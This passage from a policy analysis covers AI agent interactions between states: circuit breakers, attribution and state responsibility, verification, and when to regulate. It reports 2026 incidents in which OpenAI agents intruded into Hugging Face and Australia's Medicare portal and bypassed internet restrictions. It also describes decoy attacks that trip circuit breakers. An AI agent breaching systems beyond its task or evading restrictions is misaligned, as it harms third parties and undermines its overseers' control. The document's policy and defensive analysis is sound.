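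Circuit breakers let agents operate normally until something looks wrong, then pause them. Sensible triggers would include ten exchanges with the same opponent, a sudden increase in speed, or the spread of the exchange to a third party's network. The breaker should run outside the agent, so that an attacker who has tricked the agent cannot also switch off the breaker. A state can install a breaker alone, but a joint halt requires states to agree on how long the pause lasts and what each agent must stop doing.

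De-escalation signals need the most cooperation, because the other side has to recognise them. A message such as "we have stopped and a person is reviewing this" should carry a digital signature and a time limit. Since announcements proved unreliable in Payne's simulations, the sender should back the message with a visible action, such as ending all outgoing attack traffic for 60 seconds. If the other side stops too, both agents can extend the pause until their governments talk over a hotline.

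Keeping agents out of nuclear command is the most important limit, because a mistake there could have the worst consequences. Rickli and Knappe call integrating agents into nuclear command, control and communications speculative, so governments can still rule it out easily. Leaders' pledges cover the launch decision, but an agent could start a crisis without having any part in that decision. For example, if a foreign agent entered a country's missile-warning network, that country might think someone was trying to blind it before an attack.

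Each state can keep its agents out of its own nuclear systems and forbid them to enter its rivals'. But an agent may not realise that a satellite link or power supplier serves a nuclear base, and states are unlikely to publish a complete list of the services their nuclear bases rely on. Agents should therefore need human permission to enter any foreign military network, or the systems of any supplier that might serve one.

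### Does the side that pauses lose?

Supporters of faster military AI think pauses would let the enemy win. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, by the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, quotes Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, who predicted that agents would win before weaker forces "even grasp that the game is under way". Scale AI had a Pentagon contract to supply agents for military planning, so Wang had a commercial interest in his argument, but that does not make it wrong. Project Ploughshares replies that designers should build military systems for oversight and intervention as well as speed.

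Speed clearly matters in some cases. If blocking an intruder fails and the only way left to save a network is to break into the attacker's server, a 15-minute wait could mean losing the network. Rickli and Knappe accept that the first military to adopt agents effectively could gain a significant advantage. They also describe a "first-mover disadvantage", in which a state that rushes ahead could field agents with security flaws while its rivals learn from its mistakes. If an enemy used such flaws to compromise an agent, it would harm its own side more quickly because of its speed.

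Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how likely the exchange is to be a spiral that neither government wants. Call this probability *p*. Suppose that pausing during a deliberate attack costs the defender 2 units of damage, while failing to pause during an unwanted spiral costs 50. Pausing is better when

50*p* > 2(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 4%. These costs are invented, and the calculation assumes that the pause ends the spiral. But it shows why a government might reasonably pause even when it thinks an attack is probably deliberate.

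In an open war, *p* may be close to zero, and the argument for pausing mostly disappears. These tools therefore work best in peacetime and in crises where both sides still hope to avoid fighting. Governments should decide in advance who may loosen the limits in wartime, but keep the separation from nuclear command in all circumstances. Even a state that expects to win quickly should worry that its opponent might respond to the threat by switching its own weapons to automatic operation.

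An opponent could also trip a circuit breaker on purpose, staging a noisy attack to halt the defender's agents and then sending the real attack from somewhere else. Financial markets offer only indirect evidence about this, because the false triggers that worried regulators came from mistaken trades. The markets' limit up-limit down mechanism is still a useful model because it blocks extreme trades and lets reasonable ones through. A cyber circuit breaker should similarly stop counterattacks against one opponent and leave blocking, monitoring and recovery running everywhere. A decoy attack would then give the attacker some protection from retaliation, but the network would still be defended.

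Repeated triggering is harder to deal with. An attacker could keep the defender's agent permanently out of action by forcing a 15-minute halt four times an hour. A second halt within an hour should therefore bring in an officer who stays on duty, follows the exchange and can authorise specific responses. Short halts also make false alarms less disruptive. CME's automatic safeguard briefly paused trading 77 times in 2010, usually in energy and farm products. Cyber agents could start with a one-minute pause and move to a full review only if the exchange resumed.

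Keeping the triggers secret would make them harder to exploit, but a rival that does not know a halt is possible may mistake it for a failure or a trick. States could therefore announce that their agents have circuit breakers, how long a halt lasts and how they will signal it, but keep the exact thresholds secret. They should also vary the thresholds from time to time, since an attacker could discover fixed ones by testing the agent repeatedly.

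## Attributing an agent's actions and checking compliance

A pause in an exchange between agents gives officials time to act, but to know which government to call, they must establish which agent acted, who operated it and whether a state is responsible for what it did. Engineers can often identify the agent and its operator, but state responsibility is a legal question that even perfect technical evidence may not settle.

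### Finding the agent and its operator

Investigators usually start with the intruder's network addresses, the commands it ran and any files it left behind. This evidence can show that the intruder was an AI agent without showing whose agent it was. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (quoted in Hendrix, *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI*, 2026). Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was the source (Mondaq, *When AI Becomes the Hacker*). OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July (Clyde & Co, *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor*, 2026).

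Identifying the model does not show who was running it, because many customers use the same closed model and anyone can run a model with published weights. The companies involved usually hold better evidence. A cloud provider knows who rented the server, and a developer may have a record of every command its agent sent.

Small details can link the victim's records to the operator's. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's agent created a test file on the server and read it back, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The time and contents of such a file should appear in both sets of records. One detail is rarely enough, though, because a developer may have to search a huge number of runs. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If a detail matches one in a million unrelated runs, a search of a billion runs will produce about 1,000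 false matches. Adding an independent detail that matches one in 10,000 cuts the expected number to 0.1.

Australia could not start such a search because its systems had not detected the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports. It depended on OpenAI to disclose the breach, which took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the company knew about it.

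In both cases, the operator's admission settled the matter. A hostile government is unlikely to admit responsibility and may plant false evidence. In 2018, malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea carried traces pointing to North Korea. Researchers found that the attackers had forged these traces, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A government that accuses another should have at least two kinds of evidence that one forger could not easily control at once, such as the victim's logs and a cloud provider's billing records.

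### From the operator to the state

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the standard rules in its articles on state responsibility. Courts and governments rely widely on the articles, although they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies (Article 4), and of private bodies that exercise governmental authority under its law (Article 5). It is responsible even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions (Article 7). The commission wrote these rules with people and institutions in mind, not software. The simplest way to apply them to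 a military cyber agent is to treat the agent as equipment. The army chose to run it, so the agent's actions are the army's conduct.

Some scholars doubt that this will hold as agents become more autonomous. Verfassungsblog (2024) describes Jaemin Lee's argument that it would be problematic to hold owners responsible for systems that had escaped their knowledge and control, and replies that the existing framework can cover current and future systems. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on agents designed to obey treaties, also favours attributing an agent's acts to the state that deploys it, and considers legal personhood for agents unnecessary. This is the better view, because today's agents still pursue goals that people set, as Rickli and Knappe stress, and because if autonomy ended the state's responsibility, a government could reduce its liability by supervising its agents less.

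Private companies' agents fall under a different rule, Article 8, which treats private conduct as a state's if the people concerned act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about how much control this takes. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held the United States responsible for its own support for the contra rebels, but not for everything the contras did. In the Tadić case of 1999, a criminal tribunal accepted "overall control", which meant helping to plan and supervise military operations as well as providing money and equipment. The ICJ kept to its stricter test in 2007. Under either test, a government does not become responsible for a company's agents just by funding the company or buying its products. It can become responsible later if it acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own (Article 11).

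A government whose agent exceeded its instructions might plead *force majeure*, meaning that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply with its obligation. Article 23 rules out this plea if the state caused the situation or had assumed the risk of it. A ministry that kept running an agent after tests showed that it regularly exceeded its instructions would struggle to use this defence.

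### The disputed duty of due diligence

Due diligence means that a state takes reasonable care to stop people from using its territory to harm other states. A state could be responsible for failing to do this even when the harmful conduct is purely private. In the classic case, Corfu Channel, mines in Albanian waters killed more than 40 British sailors in 1946. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

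States disagree about whether this duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in a legal toolkit from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, lists Australia, France, Germany, Japan and eight others among those that say it does, and Canada, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among those that present it as a voluntary norm. The sceptics' best evidence is that the UN experts' text on the use of territory is voluntary, as UNIDIR's *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023) describes it. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, think it is wrong to treat the question as all or nothing, because existing law contains a patchwork of protective duties that can require care even if no single rule covers cyberspace.

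The states that accept a binding duty also limit it. They require reasonable efforts, not success. Austria says the duty applies when a state knows, or should know, about the harmful activity, and that the state must at least inform the victim. But Austria does not expect states to monitor all their networks at all times. The Czech Republic says the duty applies only when the activity has serious consequences, such as harm to healthcare facilities.

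The words "should know" matter most for AI agents, because if only actual knowledge counted, a government could avoid the duty by never asking its companies what their agents had done. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that notification was at their own discretion. Australia now plans to make reporting mandatory. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that it is also considering an offence of failing to prevent such incidents. States that host advanced AI developers could agree that due diligence requires them to have a reporting law, which would make ignorance a weaker excuse.

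### A worked case: the hospital network

A company in Country A asks its agent to compare hospital waiting times abroad. Country B's public figures are incomplete, so the agent looks for more and finds a flaw in a hospital network's reporting server. It enters the server and runs thousands of queries. The hospitals' defensive agent treats the queries as an attack and disconnects the server, along with a booking system that depends on it. Three hospitals postpone operations for nine hours.

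The logs show that two agents contributed to the harm. The company's agent broke in, and the hospitals' agent cut off the booking system. Investigators should record both actions. The investigators trace the queries to a cloud provider in Country C, whose billing records name the company. The company's own logs contain the same queries at the same times. With both sets of records, Country B can say with confidence that the company operated the intruding agent.

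None of this makes Country A responsible, because the company is not one of its state organs and the government gave the company no instructions. The table shows how different facts would change the result.

| Country A's part in the incident | Legal result |
|---|---|
| It did not know and had no reason to know | Not responsible |
| It learned that the agent was still in the network and did nothing | Responsible if due diligence is a binding duty; otherwise it ignored a voluntary norm |
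| It paid for the study but did not direct the agent | Probably not responsible for the intrusion |
| Its health ministry ran the agent | The intrusion is its conduct, even though the agent exceeded its instructions |
| It publicly adopted the intrusion as its own | The intrusion becomes its conduct |

Even if the intrusion counts as Country A's conduct, Country B has to show that the intrusion breached an obligation. The rule against intervention prohibits only coercive acts, and an accident isn't coercive. States also disagree about whether an intrusion with temporary effects violates sovereignty. Country B may therefore have no claim against Country A even though nobody disputes the facts.

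Domestic law may not help much either. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) finds that victims' duties to report breaches are unchanged, but that it is less clear how computer misuse offences apply and who is responsible for an agent's acts. Mondaq notes that the main American hacking statute requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Country B's most practical course may be to ask the company for compensation and Country A for help with the investigation.

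Country B should be slow to retaliate. Under Article 22, a state may respond to a wrongful act with countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state that committed the wrong. If Country B disrupts Country A's networks and Country A turns out not to be responsible, Country B may be the only state that has broken international law.

### What outsiders could check

Attribution concerns a single incident, whereas verification means checking whether a state keeps its promises, including when no incident is known. The available methods reveal different things about each instrument.

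| Instrument | What outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment standards | Permissions, identifiers and logging, through third-party audits | Changes after the audit; undeclared agents |
| Shared tests | Test results, by rerunning a sample | Whether the tested version is the one in use |
| Norms on protected targets | Detected intrusions, by matching both sides' logs | Undetected intrusions; who gave the order |
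| Incident notification | Whether a known incident was reported on time | Incidents that only the operator notices |
| Escalation limits | Circuit breakers, through a demonstration | Whether they stay switched on in a crisis |
| Limits on training | Large computing sites, through inspections and power use | Small or hidden sites |

States can make logs harder to falsify while keeping them secret until an incident. Each day, an operator could send the other side a hash, a short code computed from that day's log. After an incident, the operator would release the relevant log, and the other side would recompute the hash. If the log had been altered since the hash was sent, the two hashes would differ. Matching hashes would not show that the operator had logged every agent or every action.

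Audits and inspections of test results provide more detail, because outsiders can examine an agent's permissions and watch how it behaves, but they also expose more. *Treaty-Following AI* describes this as a trade-off between security and transparency, because monitoring that reassures a rival may also reveal sensitive information to it. Intelligence agencies can find agents that a state has hidden, but they may be unable to publish the proof without exposing their sources. Small states often lack both the access that audits and inspections require and intelligence agencies able to find hidden agents.

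*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of verification for large-scale AI development and deployment. It warns that researchers have explored many mechanisms but have done little to clarify how to combine them so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Adding methods does not help if they all miss the same thing. For example, a log review and an audit would both miss an agent that the state never declared, so a good combination would include evidence that doesn't depend on the state's declarations, such as reports from victims or whistleblowers.

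### Why conduct is harder to check than hardware

Outsiders can count computer chips when there are many of them, because the substations and cooling equipment they need are hard to hide from satellites. For example, 100,000 chips that draw a kilowatt each need 100 megawatts of power. But an agent that breaks into a foreign network may need only one rented server, which satellites could not pick out.

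Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible. They argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. Inspections are well suited to checking limits on hardware or training, but inspectors would learn little about how a data centre's agents behave unless the operator also gave them access to its logs.

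Sampling also works better for hardware than for agents' actions. If a state declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 10% of them elsewhere, inspectors who look for 50 chips chosen at random have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If an agent breaks a rule in one session out of 10,000, inspectors who read 1,000 random sessions have only about a 10% chance of seeing a violation (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). The second example uses a much lower rate because a single intrusion into a power station could start a crisis, whereas a few missing chips are harmless.

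An agent's conduct can also change too quickly for inspections to catch. A state needs months to build a new computing site, but an operator can turn a permitted agent into a forbidden one by changing a line in its instructions, and change it back before inspectors arrive. The same command may be lawful or unlawful depending on who authorised it. For example, an engineer repairing a hospital server and an intruder disabling it may use an identical command to shut it down.

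*Treaty-Following AI* suggests a way to avoid part of this problem. States would design their agents to follow instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty, and could then verify the agents' design instead of every action. The article focuses on agents that states deploy, not private ones. Even for state agents, a rival state would need to confirm that the version it examined is the one in use, and that the deploying state has no unrestricted agent running elsewhere.

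### Are unverifiable promises worthless?

The strongest historical evidence for scepticism is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned an entire class of weapons but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped to negotiate it, went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected the truth could not prove it. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Most other parties appear to have complied, but their compliance did not protect countries within reach of Soviet weapons.

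An agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping in September 2015 gives some support to the opposite view. Each promised that his government would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through cyberspace for commercial advantage. They created no inspectorate, but security companies could see many intrusions in their customers' networks. In 2016, one of these companies, FireEye, reported a sharp fall in intrusions by groups based in China. The fall had begun in 2014, so the agreement does not fully explain it, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement probably brought some restraint for a few years, which is useful if governments do not assume it will last.

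Partial verification is also useful in theory. In the earlier model of conditional restraint, suppose shared logs and faster reporting let victims trace half of violations instead of a tenth. Restraint would then be worthwhile if the two sides had at least a 50% chance of meeting again, instead of 83%.

The two cases differ mainly in where a violation leaves evidence. The Soviet Union could develop weapons entirely on its own territory, whereas a hacker has to enter someone else's network. A promise to keep agents out of foreign hospitals is therefore more like the 2015 agreement, since victims will notice at least some violations. A promise to keep agents out of a state's own nuclear command is more like the ban on biological weapons, because a state could break it in secret. Governments should still make the nuclear promise, since keeping it protects each state from its own agents' mistakes,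 but they should not give up any defence in return for a rival's promise.

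## Deciding when to act

SIPRI recommends that governments press for safety measures now. It argues in an essay that windows for effective measures "can close very quickly", and that adding measures after broad adoption is often "costly and cumbersome". It offers almost no evidence for these claims and does not explain what drives up the cost, though at least four things could.

Changes to how agents exchange messages are easier to make before interfaces are installed, because a change such as a new identifier works fully only if both sides have adopted it. If half of all operators adopt the identifier and their agents meet at random, both agents have it in only 25% of encounters (0.5 × 0.5). At 90% adoption, both have it in 81%. An operator that refuses agents without the identifier while half of all agents lack it loses half its contacts, so each operator waits for the others. Developers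 avoid this problem if they include the identifier in the first version.

Restrictions are also harder to add after organizations have invested in a system. A company that has given 200 agents broad access to its systems must review every connection to tighten permissions, and it may find that some of its work now depends on the excess access.

Parson (2016) observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that by the time regulators understand a technology's harms, some groups already have a stake in its continued use. Kenddrick Chan, Chris Alden and Corneliu Bjola apply this reasoning to AI agents in an article for the 2026 G7 summit at Évian. They expect common standards to become more disruptive and meet stronger resistance as dependence on proprietary systems becomes entrenched. They ask G7 leaders to accept one another's safety assessments of high-risk agents and to set up a shared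 incident-reporting system.

Finally, armed forces are reluctant to give up a weapon their plans depend on. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and in 2025 five European states near Russia decided to leave it. An army whose cyber defence relied on fast, unsupervised agents might reject any rule that slowed those agents down.

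These mechanisms make it plausible that late measures are more burdensome than early ones. But acting early is wise only if governments already know enough to choose the right measures, and SIPRI does not defend that premise.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why it is hard to decide when to control a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, control is "costly and slow". In 1908, for example, manufacturers could easily have changed the design of the car, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution it would cause.

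Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that researchers often cite Collingridge's dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work, which includes ways around it. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options they could correct quickly and cheaply, to avoid high fixed costs when the cost of correction was unknown, and to keep several technical options open. He also warned that competition can narrow the options, because rivals concentrate on improving one design instead of exploring others.

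Parson thinks experience refutes the bleakest version of the dilemma. Industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well, especially where the technology was new but caused harm in familiar ways, or where a fairly small number of competent organisations ran it, as in nuclear power and aviation. They have struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend heavily on how people respond to a technology, and with loosely defined technologies, among which Parson includes AI.

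Interaction risks fall into both the easy and the hard categories. Security engineers have dealt with impersonation and stolen credentials for decades, so governments know enough to require authentication and least-privilege access today. They know much less about escalation, which depends on how rival states train and instruct their agents, or about what very large groups of agents might do. For these harder risks, Parson recommends adopting controls before the evidence is complete, provided regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn.

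### Three late repairs

Email, internet routing and air traffic all depend on machines with different owners working together. In each case, engineers added an important safeguard long after the system was in wide use.

The designers of email in the 1980s gave it little security, so a sender could easily pose as someone else. DMARC, a standard published in 2015, lets the owner of a domain such as example.com tell receiving servers whether to deliver, mark as spam or reject messages that fail an authenticity check. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that put adoption below 5% before 2019 and at about 50% of the million most popular domains in 2025.

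Large email providers helped to drive this growth. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending either of them 5,000 or more emails a day would need a DMARC record, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. But senders could comply by using the weakest setting, a request that receiving servers take no action. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found that 458,467 of the top million domains had a record in July 2026, 11 years after the standard appeared, but only 46.9% of those, or about 215,000, enforced it.

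Chenard (2026), in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, found better results among the most popular sites, where 58.1% published a record and 64% of those enforced it, or about 37% of the total. Both authors work for email companies, but others can check the public records they measured. Agent identifiers could fail in the same way unless services refuse agents without them.

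Internet routing has taken longer to fix. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, using a protocol from 1989 that cannot check whether these claims are true. In 2008, Pakistan's national telecoms company tried to block YouTube domestically and accidentally made it unreachable for much of the world. The Internet Engineering Task Force standardised a remedy in 2012, according to *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025). The holder of a block of addresses signs a record of which network may announce the block, and other networks filter out announcements that conflict with the record.

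Signed records took 12 years to cover most routes for IPv4, the older type of internet address. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) dates that milestone to 1 May 2024. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) puts coverage at almost 60% of all address blocks in late 2025, and Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) gives 67% for 29 June 2026.

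Filtering has spread more slowly than signing. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), by APNIC, the registry that allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts filtering at a little over 22% in Indonesia. Operators worry that filtering will block legitimate traffic. They see signing as low-risk, but a mistake while North Korea was signing its four routes caused a national outage.

Late repairs can also be quick. Coverage of China's routes rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, according to *China Rolls out the ROAs* by the network-monitoring company Kentik. China's national registry published the records, mostly for a handful of very large carriers. Gouda and colleagues estimate that action by ten organisations could raise worldwide coverage by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6, the newer type of address. A few developers supply most of the advanced agents, so they too could add a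 safeguard quickly, but not to the copies of published models that other people run.

Collision avoidance on airliners is the closest precedent for interacting agents. When two equipped aircraft are about to collide, their systems exchange signals to coordinate instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists a December 1994 US mandate for an early version, about four decades after the first jet airliners. Europe followed in January 2000, and ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, required version 7 from 2003.

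The airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) reduces the risk of collision by a factor of 25 when both aircraft have it and both crews obey it, according to the *ACAS Safety Letter* from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. Regulators could enforce the requirement to carry it because they controlled access to airspace. When Europe ended its last exemptions in September 2001, some operators could no longer fly many of their aircraft there, according to an ICAO conference paper.

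Even this successful standard had a serious flaw. Version 7.0 of TCAS II could not reverse its instructions while the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew followed its system's instruction to descend, while the other followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, although its system instructed it to climb. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) lists the flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and in an accident near Yaizu, Japan, in 2001. FlightGlobal cites an analysis that equated the risk from version 7.0's weaknesses to one mid-air collision in Europe every three years. The deadline for upgrading existing aircraft was January 2017, more than 14 years after Überlingen.

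A bank or cloud provider can exclude unlabelled agents from its own systems, much as Europe excluded unequipped aircraft, but no regulator can exclude a rival state from the internet. SIPRI's warning about late measures is therefore more convincing for measures that thousands of operators must adopt together than for those that a few gatekeepers can impose.

### Where deployment stood in late 2026

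In 2025, SIPRI described agents as limited to relatively simple tasks, such as managing calendars and booking flights. That description is out of date. SIPRI never treated those limits as a reason to wait, but its description suggested that governments had more time to act than they did.

METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. SIPRI cited an estimate that this length doubled about every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated it at 214 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. By May 2026, METR estimated it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

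These figures are uncertain. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both give a doubling time of about four months. A 50% success rate is also far too low a standard for an agent that runs a power station. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks, but this is a forecast from a company that sells such systems.

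Businesses have adopted agents more slowly than developers have improved them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on AI, and companies may mean different things by "scaling". The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that AI use among American firms rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, but this covers all AI, not just agents.

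Military adoption is harder to measure because armed forces publish little about it. Besides the Maven targeting system, the US defence department has a project called Agent Network to develop agents for battle management and decision support, which is part of its AI strategy of January 2026. Rickli and Knappe describe military as well as commercial "adoption races", and call for regulation before deployment at scale. Deployment in large companies and military planning has probably gone too far for governments to start from scratch, though nuclear command is still an exception.

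### The case for waiting

A rule written too early can lock in the wrong design. If a government had standardised agents' messages in mid-2024, before Anthropic released MCP and Google announced A2A, its rule might already be obsolete. The flaw in the aircraft system shows that even experienced regulators can miss a mistake in a standard for interacting machines.

Many early uses of agents may also disappear without any regulation. The consultancy Gartner forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. A forecast is weak evidence, but agents' current limits support this one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Regulators could waste years writing detailed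 rules for products that are soon abandoned.

Accidents can also provide knowledge and political will. India required collision avoidance systems after a mid-air collision in 1996, and the American military did so after losing an aircraft near Namibia in 1997. This is a much weaker reason to wait when agents are involved in a conflict between states, because the first serious accident could start a war. Regulators can also act without a disaster, as Europe did when it mandated the systems for aircraft through a planned process.

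A simple comparison shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a measure costs 1 to adopt now and *m* to adopt later, and there is a probability *q* that the early version turns out to be wrong. Replacing a wrong version later costs *m*, plus *k* to undo it. Acting now is cheaper on average when 1 + *q*(*m* + *k*) < *m*, or

*q* < (*m* − 1)/(*m* + *k*).

If adopting an instrument late costs five times as much as adopting it early, and undoing a mistake costs nothing, governments should act now unless the chance of a mistake is above 80%. If undoing a mistake costs three times as much as early adoption, the limit falls to 50%. If late adoption costs only 1.5 times as much as early adoption, the limit is 33% even when undoing a mistake costs nothing.

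These figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out any harm that occurs while governments wait, harm that would strengthen the case for acting early. The comparison still shows that how easily a measure can be undone matters, as well as the drawbacks of delay. An organisation can relax an agent's permissions in an afternoon, but a worldwide identifier system could be almost as hard to remove as to install.

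For measures that are hard to undo, governments could prepare early and decide the details later. For example, developers could reserve an optional field for a verifiable identifier in their protocols now, with little effort. Once shared tests had shown what the field should contain, governments could make it compulsory and set a date after which critical services must refuse agents that leave it empty. Without that date, the identifier could end up like DMARC, an email authentication standard that many domains have adopted without enforcing.

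### Did the summer of 2026 reopen the window?

The breaches at Hugging Face and Medicare gave governments new knowledge and a reason to act. By the end of the year, Australia was planning to require incident reports, and the United States and China had agreed to open an incident channel.

OpenAI also slowed down, announcing in August a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports a broader pause in September, which covered training and the use of tools by its most capable models. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

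The summer's events therefore created another opportunity to adopt reporting rules and incident channels, which depend mainly on political attention. They probably did little to help establish common protocols, because OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, between its two pauses, and customers could keep connecting the agents they already had.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for industry coordination on the pace of development and for global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed with the general aim. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Later that month, the Associated Press reported that Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI.

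Slowing development would mainly give more time to learn. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, then after a six-month pause they would handle tasks about a third as long as they would have without it (2^−1.5 ≈ 0.35). Slower releases would also make shared testing more practical. In the earlier example of ten developers, halving the number of releases would halve the annual retesting.

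But a slowdown in development would not stop the spread of existing agents. If adoption continued at the past year's rate in McKinsey's survey, the share of large companies scaling up agents would rise by six or seven percentage points in six months. The cost of changing the agents' interfaces would also rise, unless governments and developers used the time to agree on standards. Developers that did not join the slowdown could catch up or move ahead.

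A government can gain more control by delaying its own use of agents in critical infrastructure and military networks. It can do this without anyone else's agreement, although it gives up whatever advantage the agents would have brought.

### An order of steps

The table starts with steps that a state can take alone and easily correct. Reporting comes next because the political attention of 2026 will fade. Reserving room in protocols comes before shared tests because interfaces are spreading quickly. Compulsory identifiers come after the tests so that the tests can shape them. The steps can overlap, and talks on norms should start now because they take years.

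| Step | What closes the window | Signs that it is closing | What governments can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit agents' permissions, keep logs and test ways to stop them | Daily work comes to depend on broad access | Staff keep asking for exceptions; nobody can stop an agent without halting a service | Tighten one system at a time, starting with critical infrastructure |
| 2. Keep agents out of nuclear command and limit what cyber agents may do | Military plans assume responses at machine speed | Exercises leave out human approval; rivals announce automatic responses | Add pauses and ceilings in peacetime; remove agents from nuclear systems at greater cost |
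| 3. Require incident reports and staff the incident channels | Public attention fades and companies organise against reporting | Bills stall; governments postpone meetings | Prepare a text and use the next incident to pass it |
| 4. Reserve room for identifiers in protocols | Many services depend on formats without it | Developers refuse changes that break older versions; incompatible formats multiply | Add identifiers at gateways, such as banks and cloud providers |
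| 5. Run shared tests | Developers withdraw access, or release versions faster than hosts can test them | Most results expire before publication | Test published models and the riskiest pairs |
| 6. Make identifiers and authentication compulsory | Unlabelled agents carry too much business to refuse | Exemptions grow; operators add labels that nobody checks | Have critical services refuse unlabelled agents from a fixed date |
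| 7. Agree norms among states | States come to value uses that a norm would forbid | Doctrines and budgets assume those uses; the Geneva talks settle a definition that omits connected agents | Seek a narrower norm, or one among fewer states |
| 8. Add checks on compliance | Operators build logging systems whose records rivals cannot compare | States refuse to discuss common log formats | Rely on victims' evidence, whistleblowers and intelligence |
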